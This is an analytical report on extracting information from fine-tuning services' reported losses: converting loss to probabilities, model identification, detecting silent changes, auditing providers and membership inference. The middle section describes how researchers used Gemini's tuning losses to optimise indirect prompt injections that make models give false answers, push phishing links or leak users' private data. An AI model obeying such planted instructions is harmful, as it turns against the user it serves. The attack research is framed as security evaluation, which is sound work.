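Suppose the service reports a loss of 0.40 for a one-token answer. This is a mean over three tokens, so the total loss is 1.20 nats. If the two extra tokens have probability 1, the whole loss comes from the answer, and the answer's probability is *e* to the power of −1.20, or 0.30. Reading 0.40 as the loss on the answer alone would give *e* to the power of −0.40, or 0.67.

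If the rule holds for longer answers, the probability of an answer of m tokens is

P(answer | prompt) = *e* to the power of −(m + 2) × reported loss

For "The Indian Ocean", the three-token example with a probability of 0.1, the service would report a loss of 2.303 divided by 5, or 0.461. Someone who multiplied this by three instead of five would get a probability of 0.25.

Two tokens hardly affect the mean loss over a hundred-token answer, but the calculated probability of the whole answer is still too high by a factor of *e* raised to twice the reported loss, whatever the answer's length. At a reported loss of 1, that factor is 7.4 for both a one-token and a hundred-token answer. The error matters less for a long answer only because the answer's probability is so small that a factor of seven seldom changes any conclusion.

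Cocola and Chua have not tested longer answers, however. A longer reply probably has the same number of extra tokens, since formatting does not normally depend on length, but a conversation with several replies could have extra tokens for each one. The colour experiment also can't show how OpenAI averages the loss across answers of different lengths in a batch. Every answer had one visible token, so averaging over all tokens and averaging answer by answer would have given the same result.

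### Whether the correction holds for an unmodified model

The correction assumes that the model is nearly certain of the two extra tokens. In the colour experiment, training made it so, using thousands of one-word answers in the same form. A tiny learning rate, used to measure the original GPT-4.1, doesn't teach the model this pattern. The number of extra tokens should stay the same, but their probabilities may change. The colour experiment did not test this, so what follows is reasoning about how the loss should behave.

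The loss alone gives only the product of the probabilities of all the counted tokens. For a one-token answer with a reported loss of 0.40, the answer's probability times those of the two extra tokens is 0.30. The answer's probability is therefore 0.30 if the extra tokens are certain, and 0.50 if their joint probability is 0.6. The corrected figure is a lower limit on the answer's probability because the joint probability of the extra tokens cannot exceed 1.

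How far the true value lies above that limit depends on what the extra tokens are, which Cocola and Chua could not determine. They think one is probably an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the reply, and the other is another special token. They note that the two do not necessarily come after the visible answer. Any chat model, fine-tuned or not, should predict a formatting token with near certainty if it appears in the same place in every conversation. The end-of-sequence token is more likely to create a gap between the limit and the true value, because its probability depends on whether the model would have stopped there. When asked for a colour, the original GPT-4.1 might well put a full stop after "Blue" or go on to explain its choice.

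The problem is much worse when the target text breaks off mid-sentence. Suppose a customer cuts "The Indian Ocean" to "The Indian", which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Suppose also that the model gives a probability of 0.001 (an invented figure) to the reply ending there, and that the other extra token is certain. The four counted tokens then have a total loss of 2.08 + 6.91 = 8.99 nats, and the service reports their mean, 2.25. The formula above would then give a probability of 0.000125, a thousand times too low. An outsider who wants to score passages from a book or an article should therefore end them where a reply could naturally end.

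OpenAI's fine-tuning guidance limits each GPT-4.1 example to 65,536 tokens and says the service removes any excess from the end. A customer whose example has a short answer after a very long prompt could therefore unintentionally lose some or all of the answer. It is unclear whether the service still adds an end-of-sequence token after the cut.

Token accuracy offers a partial check. The check uses a one-token answer that the model is known to rank first, because it gives that answer when prompted normally. If the model also ranks both extra tokens first, the accuracy will be 1. An accuracy of 0.67 would mean that it did not rank one of them first, and the correction would then be badly off. But an accuracy of 1 does not prove that the correction is right, because a token can rank first with a probability of only 0.5, which adds 0.69 nats to the total.

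Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes some of the uncertainty, as it does for Gemini's unexplained offset. If the reported loss is 0.40 for "Blue" and 0.90 for "Green", the totals differ by 3 × 0.50 = 1.5 nats, so "Blue" is about 4.5 times as probable. Any extra token before the answer cancels exactly. The end-of-sequence token cancels only if the model is equally likely to stop after either answer, which is a reasonable assumption for two colours but not for a complete sentence and a fragment.

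A customer could also test whether the reported loss includes an end-of-sequence token. If every extra token came before the answer, adding words to the answer could never lower the total loss, because each new token adds a loss of zero or more. With an end-of-sequence token, the total can fall when the added words complete the sentence. In the example above, it would fall from 8.99 nats for "The Indian" to little more than 2.30 for "The Indian Ocean", provided that the model readily stops after "Ocean". The customer has to multiply each reported loss by the right number of tokens to get the totals, so this would also test the formula on answers of more than one token.

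The most direct test would be to repeat for GPT-4.1 the comparison that Labunets and colleagues made for Gemini. OpenAI's ordinary interface has returned log-probabilities for the most probable tokens, so a customer could look up the log-probability of a one-token answer, then submit the same prompt and answer for tuning with a very small learning-rate multiplier. The two extra tokens' contribution is three times the reported loss, minus the answer's own loss. Repeating this with different kinds of answer would show when that contribution is small enough to ignore. The test is also worth running on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, for which Cocola and Chua have only preliminary evidence of two extra tokens. Existing customers can still run it before the service closes.

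## Searching for prompt injections with Gemini's losses

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text a language model will read, hoping the model will obey it instead of the user. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise their latest email, and the email might tell the assistant to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. This injection is indirect because it arrives in the email, not in the user's own request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google DeepMind, attributes the weakness to the way current models process prompts, which does not reliably separate instructions they should trust from data they should not.

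Small changes in wording, including adding strings of tokens that are meaningless to people, can affect whether an injection works. Most attempts fail, and the model's replies to two failed attempts may look the same even if one nearly worked. The loss can show which attempt came closer. Labunets and colleagues used the response an attacker would want as the target text, then used Gemini's reported losses to rank candidate wordings by how probable each made that response.

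Searching for prompt injections is a demanding test of the losses, because the offset could differ between candidate wordings and the recovered order of the shuffled losses was partly wrong.

### Forty injections and a stricter judge

Of the 56 prompt injections in PurpleLlama, a set of security tests that Meta published for language models, Labunets and colleagues sampled 40 indirect ones. They left out those written in unusual encodings, which Gemini did not follow. In each example, a user asks about a document such as a web page or a piece of code. The document contains a manually written instruction to do something else, such as give a false answer or direct the user to a phishing site.

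OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each response by answering a yes-or-no question about it. PurpleLlama's questions were often too lenient. One question was only whether the response contained a certain false number, so a response that quoted the number while warning the user about the planted instruction counted as a successful attack. Labunets and colleagues rewrote the questions so that an attack succeeded only if Gemini gave the attacker's answer with no hint that anything was wrong. Because Gemini's answers vary between attempts, the team scored everything 20 times and averaged the results.

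A control experiment repeated the whole search with random numbers in place of the losses. Any improvement in the control must come from something other than the losses, such as the disruptive effect of odd tokens around the instruction or the luck of trying many versions.

| Model | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with real losses | Gain from the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
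| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 21.5 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 20.7 points |

The losses therefore account for about 21 points on each model, or eight to nine of the 40 injections, which is slightly more than half of the total improvement. Press coverage overlooked the random-number control. Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025) reported that the method more than doubled the baseline success rates, which is true for 1.5 Flash (2.4 times) and nearly true for 1.0 Pro (1.9 times). Compared with the control, the real losses raised success by factors of only 1.5 and 1.3, respectively.

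Success also varied with the attacker's aim. Injections that tried to send users to a fake password-reset page worked only about 10% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro, perhaps because Google had trained the models to resist phishing. Injections that tried to mislead the model about the output of a code snippet worked 40% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 80% on 1.0 Pro. In every other category, the success rate was above 60% on both models.

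Each injection took 90 tuning jobs. A job lasted about 10 minutes on 1.0 Pro and up to 40 on 1.5 Flash, so a search took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 on 1.5 Flash. Running the searches for all 40 injections one after another would have taken 25 days on 1.0 Pro and 100 days on 1.5 Flash. Google did not charge for tuning at the time. The only expense was prompting the models to score the results, which cost $0.18 per injection on 1.0 Pro and $0.02 on 1.5 Flash, for a total of less than $10.

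### Lucky scores and small numbers

For each injection, Labunets and colleagues counted the version with the highest score at any point in the search. This inflates every searched result. Suppose an injection works 40% of the time whatever tokens surround it. If someone scores 40 versions of it 20 times each, the best will show a success rate of about 64% on average, purely by luck. The score of an injection that always works or never works isn't inflated, so the effect on the whole set is smaller, but it could still explain part of the control's lead over the original injections. For 15 ambiguous examples, the searches also had the advantage of starting from a version with a clearer lead-in, which the originals lacked.

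Both advantages applied equally to the control and to the search with real losses, so they are a much weaker explanation for the 21-point gap between them. Labunets and colleagues also tried the injections found on 1.0 Pro on another release of the same model, with the randomness in its answers turned off. The original injections succeeded 42.5% of the time, those from the control 62.5%, and those from the real losses 88.0%. Without that randomness, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so lucky scoring runs can't account for the 25.5-point gap between the control and the real losses.

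The published error margins, 3.5 to 4.2 points for the searched results, cover only the variation between scoring runs, not the choice of injections. With 40 yes-or-no outcomes, a success rate of 65% has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The comparison with the control is somewhat more precise because both searches used the same 40 injections, but the true gain from the losses could easily be ten points higher or lower than measured. The close agreement between the two models is reassuring but not independent confirmation, since both were tested on the same injections.

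### Attacks on other Gemini models

Labunets and colleagues also tried the finished injections on Gemini models that had played no part in the search, this time with five scoring runs. They describe the attacks as transferring well, and the success rates are indeed high. But the control's injections transferred almost as well:

| Search run on | Tested on | Original injections | Random numbers | Real losses | Gain from the losses |
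|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 11.0 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 0.5 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% | 5.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points |

With the randomness turned off, the gain on these models was between 0 and 8 points. Injections found on 1.0 Pro kept an advantage of at least 21 points on other releases of 1.0 Pro. This pattern makes sense if the losses mainly carry information about the particular model that produced them, because wording chosen to suit one model's probabilities may not suit another's.

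Gemini 2.0 Flash is a special case because random tokens alone brought the success rate above 80%, which left little room to improve it by using the losses. Labunets and colleagues suggest that this model may be better at following instructions, including planted ones. Shi and colleagues came to a similar view from Google's tests, where models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

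### Google's own tests

Labunets and colleagues report success rates of 65.3% and 82% with 90 queries per example. They contrast this with Google's earlier report on Gemini 1.5, which they say described an automated search that succeeded only 0 to 9% of the time, despite using 15 million queries and internal access to the model.

Comparing the query counts is misleading because each "query" to Gemini is a whole tuning job, and the timed jobs held 1,000 examples each. Ninety jobs of that size return about 90,000 losses, or 3.6 million for all 40 injections, which is about a quarter of the 15 million.

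The two tests also measured different things. Google wanted a single injection that would make Gemini disclose sensitive information in many different conversations. Labunets and colleagues searched for a separate injection for each example, knew the full prompt in advance, and mostly wanted a false or misleading answer. Their task was easier, so their higher success rate does not by itself show that Google underestimated the danger.

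Google's later results are better evidence for that. In the set-up that Shi and colleagues describe, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email, and the injection in it succeeds only if Gemini actually calls its email function and sends the user's private information to the attacker. The testers built each injection on one set of invented conversations and measured it on 500 others. Two of their attacks, Beam Search and Actor Critic, were guided by probabilities from the model. Beam Search looks for helpful strings of random tokens, while Actor Critic rewrites the injection in ordinary language. A third attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), used only the model's replies. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives success rates for passport numbers (those for 1.5 Flash follow from the changes it lists):

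| Attack | Information used | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Probabilities | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Actor Critic | Probabilities | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| TAP | Replies only | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

Given the rates of 84% and 96% on 1.5 Flash, the earlier 0 to 9% seems to have been due more to a poor search than to a resistant model. The higher rates also came from a harder task than the one Labunets and colleagues set. But Google's testers could read the probabilities directly. Labunets and colleagues believe that the same attacks could use tuning losses instead, and Shi and colleagues cite their work as a reason to assume that real attackers can approximate a model's loss. Nobody seems to have tried running the Google testers' attacks on tuning losses.

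The benefit of probabilities to an attacker is less clear. Shi and colleagues found that TAP, which doesn't use them, succeeded nearly 100% of the time in almost every scenario against a version of Gemini 2.0 without special defences, usually with fewer queries than the other two attacks. An attacker without access to losses could therefore have done just as well against that model. On 2.5 Pro, however, both attacks that used probabilities succeeded about twice as often as TAP.

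All of these tests were of the model alone. Google's products add further safeguards, which would lower the success rates in practice.

### Newer models

Google has replaced Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash, and it trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that had fooled its predecessor. The training worked best against attacks that use random tokens, which are the closest to the approach of Labunets and colleagues. In a second scenario, with calendar invitations instead of emails, Shi and colleagues report that the success rate of Beam Search fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to zero on 2.5, while TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The 63.8% success rate of Beam Search on 2.5 Pro shows that the protection was uneven within one generation.

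Old injections are a poor guide to what a new search could find. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts containing injections built against Gemini 2.0 and ran them on Gemini 2.5. The share that worked fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks built against 2.5 did much better, so they write that testing only the old ones would have led them to overestimate the new model's resistance. For the same reason, trying the 2024 injections on a current Gemini model would reveal little about how much its losses could help an attacker.

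Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the search with tuning losses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise it in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and rerun a number of published attacks, but the one they chose for fine-tuning services uses harmless-looking training data to weaken a model's refusals, so it depends on changing the weights. The estimate of 21 points still comes only from one team's experiments with two old models.

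## Telling which model is being served from its losses on fixed texts

The kind of loss readings used to search for prompt injections can also be used to compare models, by measuring each model's losses on the same texts. Two separately trained models rarely give the same probabilities to the same passages, so a model's losses on enough passages can identify it. A customer could use these losses to check that a provider is running the model it advertises, and a competitor could use them to find out whether a rival's closed model derives from an open one.

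Suppose a customer has the summed losses of a served model on four texts, in nats, and the losses of two candidates on the same texts (all the numbers are invented):

| Model | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Squared distance from the served model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served model | 120 | 95 | 210 | 64 | |
| Candidate A | 121 | 94 | 211 | 65 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 131 | 108 | 196 | 70 | 522 |

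The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for A and 121 + 169 + 196 + 36 = 522 for B, so A is clearly the better match. The average loss would have been a poor way to tell, because B's average is only about 3% higher than the served model's, and B differs mainly in which texts it has low loss on.

### A map of a thousand models

In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 1,018 open models, most with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. They computed the log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The passages averaged 972 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph. A model's list of 10,000 log-probabilities is its log-likelihood vector.

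Before measuring distances, they subtracted each model's average from its own values, which removes anything that shifts all of them equally. In the example above, this step reduces the squared distances from 4 to 3 and from 522 to 458. The distance between two centred vectors then estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

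KL divergence ≈ squared distance / (2 × number of texts)

This gives 0.4 nats per text for candidate A and 57 for candidate B, but four texts are far too few for a reliable estimate.

To derive the formula, let d be the log-probability of a text under model i minus its log-probability under model j. The average of *e*ᵈ over texts that model j generates is exactly 1, because model i's probabilities add up to 1. For small d, *e*ᵈ is about 1 + d + d²/2, so the average of d is about minus half the average of d². The KL divergence of model j from model i is minus the average of d, so it is about half the mean squared difference in log-probability.

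Real passages come from neither model, and the differences are often many nats, so the formula is only approximate. Oyama and colleagues tested it on pairs drawn from 287 models that share a tokenizer. The distances correlated at 0.90 with a second estimate of the divergence. The researchers could not compare the distances with the true divergences, which are extremely difficult to compute for whole texts.

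Models of the same family mostly clustered together. The nearest neighbour of Meta's Llama 3 8B was a re-upload of it, at a divergence of 0.000005 bits per byte of text. The other nine of its ten nearest neighbours, at divergences of up to 0.33, nearly all had Llama 3 in their names. However, the ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma 2B, a Google coding model, were all coding models from other developers, the closest at 2.46. A model's nearest neighbour can therefore have a similar purpose but come from a different family, especially if the divergence is large.

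Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used the same passages to work out what counts as a large distance:

| Models compared | Median divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 4 bits | 0.49 |
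| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Distinguishing unrelated models should take fewer than 10,000 texts. If the differences between two models followed a normal distribution, estimating their divergence from 100 texts would give a standard error of about 14%, which is small compared with the gap between 0.40 and 2.2. Real differences include outliers, so Oyama and colleagues clipped the lowest 2% of their log-probabilities to limit their effect.

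### Doing the same through a fine-tuning service

All of these models had public weights, so the researchers could compute log-probabilities themselves. Nobody seems to have published a case of identifying a model from a fine-tuning service's losses. The closest case is the comparison between Gemini's two interfaces, in which Labunets and colleagues assumed that both served the same base model. We are inferring from open models that the method would work on a hosted service, and several details of these services could make it fail.

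Mean losses per token are misleading when models use different tokenizers. If one model splits a passage into 200 tokens and another into 240, and both have a summed loss of 480 nats, their means are 2.4 and 2.0, although both assign the passage the same probability. The comparison therefore requires summed losses. OpenAI reports a mean, so the customer has to multiply it by the number of tokens, including the two extra ones for GPT-4.1. A customer who suspects a substitution can't be sure of that number, because the substitute may use another tokenizer. Using the wrong number would usually make the served model look even less like the advertised one, which would help expose a substitution but not identify the substitute.

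Chat formatting also changes the probabilities. Oyama and colleagues scored bare passages, whereas a fine-tuning service scores an answer in a conversation. The customer would have to score the candidate models in the same format, which may include tokens the provider hides. The passages from the Pile would also be a poor choice for GPT-4.1 because its reported loss may include an end-of-reply token. Oyama and colleagues cut the texts into 1,024-byte chunks, so many passages stop mid-sentence, and the token would distort the loss on each by a different amount.

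Hidden tokens that add the same amount to every loss don't affect the comparison, because centring removes that amount. Pairing every passage with the same prompt should therefore have let centring remove Gemini's unexplained offset too.

Gemini's shuffled losses would have been a more serious obstacle. Suppose losses on different passages have a standard deviation of 150 nats (an invented figure). Matching 7.5% of them to the wrong passages, roughly the error rate of Labunets and colleagues, would add about 3,400 to the average squared difference, or 2.5 bits per byte for passages of 972 bytes. The model would then look further from itself than two random models usually are from each other. The customer could discard the largest discrepancies, or avoid the problem altogether by comparing only jobs of the same size, which shared one order.

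Rounding is harder to correct for. Providers often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it costs less to run. In Kishino and colleagues' table, quantizing a model moves it about as far as fine-tuning does, so distance alone does not distinguish the two, but the direction of the change may help. They compared the changes that 8-bit quantization caused in eight Llama 2 models and found an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction, compared with 0.67 for random mixtures of models.

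### Models that share a base

Later training of the same base also makes the served model harder to identify, since a provider may serve a version that nobody outside has seen. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested whether an outsider could recognise a known model's descendants from one log-probability per token. Across 182 variants in six families, their method scored a descendant higher than a non-descendant from the same family in 85 to 100% of comparisons. But it could not identify the specific descendant or reconstruct the family tree, and it failed when the provider used a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the conversation) designed to defeat it. They recommend treating such evidence as "triage", not as proof.

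Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) reconstructed family trees of models from log-probabilities in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, which was possible because they could choose which texts to score. Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the training examples, and a model trained further from that version keeps much of the increase. If model M assigns high log-probabilities to examples of tasks 1 and 2, and model N only to those of task 1, N is more likely to be M's parent than its child. On 25 small trees, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time when it used the actual training examples, compared with 13 to 17% for random guessing.

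Kim and Lee studied an auditor with no control over the prompts. A fine-tuning customer chooses both the prompt and the answer, which is closer to the access that Ogawa and colleagues had. But they also assumed that the investigator knows every fine-tuning task and has every model in the tree. This assumption is realistic for a company checking a contractor's work or the licence of a derived model. A competitor studying Gemini or GPT-4.1 would have neither that knowledge nor those models, and could at most hope to recognise a closed model as a relative of an open one.

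### Silent changes

A customer can check whether a closed model has changed by comparing its losses on fixed texts with earlier readings from the same model, without needing a candidate model for comparison. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) notes that providers may quantize, watermark or fine-tune a model, possibly without telling users.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 models offered by ten providers. They sent each model the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 models they followed on OpenAI's own service, but one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined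 to give details and two others did not answer, so nobody has confirmed what happened. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although small adapter updates were much harder. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The method is therefore a better choice than fine-tuning jobs wherever the ordinary interface returns log-probabilities. However, only 23% of the models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

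Fine-tuning losses might be more sensitive to model changes than log-probabilities from ordinary interfaces. Those log-probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests, so Chauvin and colleagues had to compare averages. Gemini's fine-tuning losses did not vary between identical jobs, so a customer could have resubmitted the same small file every week and treated any changed digit as a sign that the model or the software had changed.

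Methods that use only the text of the replies must allow for more variation. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the advertised open-weight model locally and counts the replies that are unusually improbable under that model. An honest provider's temperature (how randomly the software picks tokens), repetition penalties and system prompts also affect how probable the replies are, so the method first corrects for shifts that affect all the replies. With 200 requests, of which a cheaper or older model answered 10%, it flagged the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In another setting, it never detected the previous release of the same model. Sampling settings don't affect a loss reading because the model generates no text.

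### Whether the customer can trust the reported loss

The checks above assume that the provider reports its numbers honestly. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider a provider that doesn't. It might start training from a cheaper model, switch models partway, or train for one epoch on half the data when the customer has paid for three epochs on all of it. The customer may not notice, because they never see the weights.

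Losses on fixed texts would expose a careless substitution, but a determined provider could run the advertised model just long enough to compute the losses, then train or serve a cheaper one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that a provider could also invent a plausible loss curve. Even if the provider is honest, the losses describe only the model it loaded for fine-tuning, which may not be the one that answers ordinary requests.

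Jin and colleagues' remedy, AFTUNE, requires the provider to commit to its computation before it knows which parts the customer will check. The provider first publishes a hash of the base model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights. During training, it saves intermediate values at regular points in the network and sends the customer their hashes. The customer then picks some blocks of the computation, each covering a few layers and a few steps. A secure part of the provider's processor recomputes these blocks, so the weights never leave the provider's computers. If the results don't match the saved values, the provider has cheated.

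For Llama 3.1 8B, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would expose a provider that skipped half the training steps 99.3% of the time. A substitution that affected only one group of steps is harder to detect, but checking 20% of the blocks would still catch it 87 to 98% of the time, depending on block size. The recording made full fine-tuning of the two language models they tested 11 to 36% slower and required 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 examples.

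AFTUNE shows that training began from the model whose hash the provider published, but not that this was the advertised model, since a provider could publish the hash of a cheaper one from the start. Losses on fixed texts could help detect such a substitution if the customer had trustworthy values for comparison and could be sure that the reported losses came from the model with the published hash. ReplayAudit checks the second condition by rerunning selected training steps from saved copies of the model, and its prototype rejected false loss reports in targeted tests. However, the auditor needs access to the model and the saved copies, which the provider of a closed model is unlikely to give an ordinary customer.

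*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to verify a model's loss without revealing its weights. The auditor chooses the texts, and the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that the committed model has the stated loss on them. The auditor checks whether that loss falls within a range published in advance. In published results the paper cites, further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference far larger than the proof's rounding error. Unlike an ordinary loss reading, which a customer can take without the provider's help, this method requires the provider to agree to produce the proof.

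## Testing whether a text was in the training data

A customer who can measure a closed model's loss on any text might also learn something about the model's training data. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, and part of that reduction usually lasts. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call a text a member if it was in the data and a non-member if it was not. Publishers want such tests to find out whether a company used their articles without permission. Evaluators want them to detect benchmark contamination, in which questions from a standard test end up in the training data and inflate the model's score.

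Nobody seems to have published a membership test that uses loss readings from a fine-tuning service, so the evidence comes mainly from open models whose training data is public. In those models, loss is weak evidence of whether a single text was in the training data, but it can be strong evidence for a collection of texts if the tester also has similar texts the model has never seen.

### Why a low loss is not enough

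The simplest test sets a threshold and counts every text with a lower loss as a member. But as Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, point out, an easy non-member can have a lower loss than a difficult member. The mean losses per token in this example are invented:

| Text | In the training data? | Loss | Loss of a reference model | Difference |
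|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contract clause | No | 1.20 | 1.21 | −0.01 |
| Experimental poem | Yes | 3.10 | 3.16 | −0.06 |

A loss threshold of 2 would flag the clause as training data and miss the poem. The clause has a low loss because thousands of contracts contain similar wording. A reference model trained on neither text also gives the clause a low loss, so subtracting the reference model's loss from each text's loss removes most of the effect of how hard the text is to predict. The remaining difference suggests that the poem was in the training data.

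The ideal reference is the same model trained without the text being tested. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest tests, approximates this by training many reference models on different subsets of the data. It then compares the target model's loss on each text with the losses of the reference models that trained on that text and of those that did not.

Other corrections need no second model. One divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, since repetitive text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, averages the losses of only the least probable tokens. Min-K% would be laborious with a fine-tuning service, which doesn't report losses for individual tokens. A Gemini customer could have recovered them by submitting longer and longer pieces of a text with the same prompt and subtracting each loss from the next, but a 500-token text would have taken 500 readings.

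A tester can also compare the suspect texts with texts of similar topic, length and difficulty that were not in the training data. If the suspect texts have consistently lower losses than these controls, it is more likely that the model was trained on them.

### Test sets that gave the answer away

Early tests seemed more accurate than they were. Researchers seldom knew what a large model had trained on, so they treated texts from before its training cutoff as members of the training set and newer texts as non-members. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests on such sets reached an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

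Newer texts mention different events and people, so a test can detect a text's age instead of whether the model was trained on it. Das and colleagues showed how serious this problem was by beating published tests with classifiers that didn't use the model at all. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that when Duan and colleagues took both training texts and unseen texts from the same collection, the tests performed barely above chance on models of up to 12 billion parameters.

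In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a more careful test set for OLMo 2, a family of models whose complete training data is public. They matched members and non-members on wording throughout, and on date and quality where they could. A classifier using only the words in each text scored 0.50, so wording no longer distinguished members from non-members. The best of 18 membership tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Plain loss scored 0.60 on the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.69 on the 32-billion-parameter model.

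Plain loss did worst on ordinary pretraining text, with an average AUC of 0.56. It reached 0.74 on data from mid-training, a later phase with more selective data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues trace the higher scores in that phase to curated mathematics problems, including the GSM8K benchmark, which is encouraging for detecting benchmark contamination. But when they deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent, or the reverse.

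### An experiment with coin flips

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided the problem by controlling which texts the model saw. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 2, had published its own run with the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents, so the researchers had an almost ideal reference model.

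The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. On average, training lowered the loss on the inserted document by 0.0221 nats per token more than on its partner, and the inserted document had the larger drop in 85.4% of pairs. Over 1,000 tokens, the average difference adds up to 22 nats, which makes the whole text about four billion times more probable.

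Even so, the effect was too small to identify most documents. The changes in loss on the documents left out had a standard deviation of 0.0286 nats per token, which is larger than the effect. With the near-ideal reference, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the test identified only 3.8% of members. Loss alone had an AUC of 0.519.

A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document's token losses caught 8.8% of members at the same false-positive rate. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%. With separate thresholds, even the unrefined score caught 52% of short Stack Exchange posts, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.

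Repetition made texts much easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers into the training data two, four or eight times, the test caught 14%, 41% and 79% of them. These figures are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs. Hayes and colleagues found a similar effect in small models, where training for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised LiRA's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A widely copied article should therefore be much easier to detect than a page that appeared once.

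Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models of up to 1 billion parameters, but LiRA never reached an AUC of 0.7 under normal training conditions. Poor reference models are therefore not the only reason tests on single texts fail. Both experiments used models that are probably far smaller than Gemini or GPT-4.1, and larger models may memorize more. In the OLMo 2 tests, however, scores did not clearly improve beyond 13 billion parameters.

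### How often a flagged text is a member

When few of the tested texts are members, meaning texts that were in the training data, most of the texts a test flags can be false positives even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. In a set of 10,000 texts with 100 members, it flags 10 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 9% of the flagged texts are members.

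Banaei and colleagues made the same calculation for their test, which caught 3.8% of members. If 5% of the tested texts are members, 17% of the flagged texts are members. If half of the tested texts are members, the figure rises to 79%. A publisher with good independent reasons for suspicion is closer to the second case, but about one in five of its accusations would still be false, and the test would miss 96% of the texts the company had used.

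### Why many texts give stronger evidence

Testing a whole collection is easier than testing a single text because random differences between texts average out. In the coin-flip experiment, the difference between an inserted document and its partner had a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats per token. Averaging over n pairs leaves the mean unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n. With 13 pairs, the standard deviation falls to 0.0086, and the mean is about 2.6 times as large.

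That is enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of pairs required depends on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same data except for the inserted documents, same order | 0.767 | 13 |
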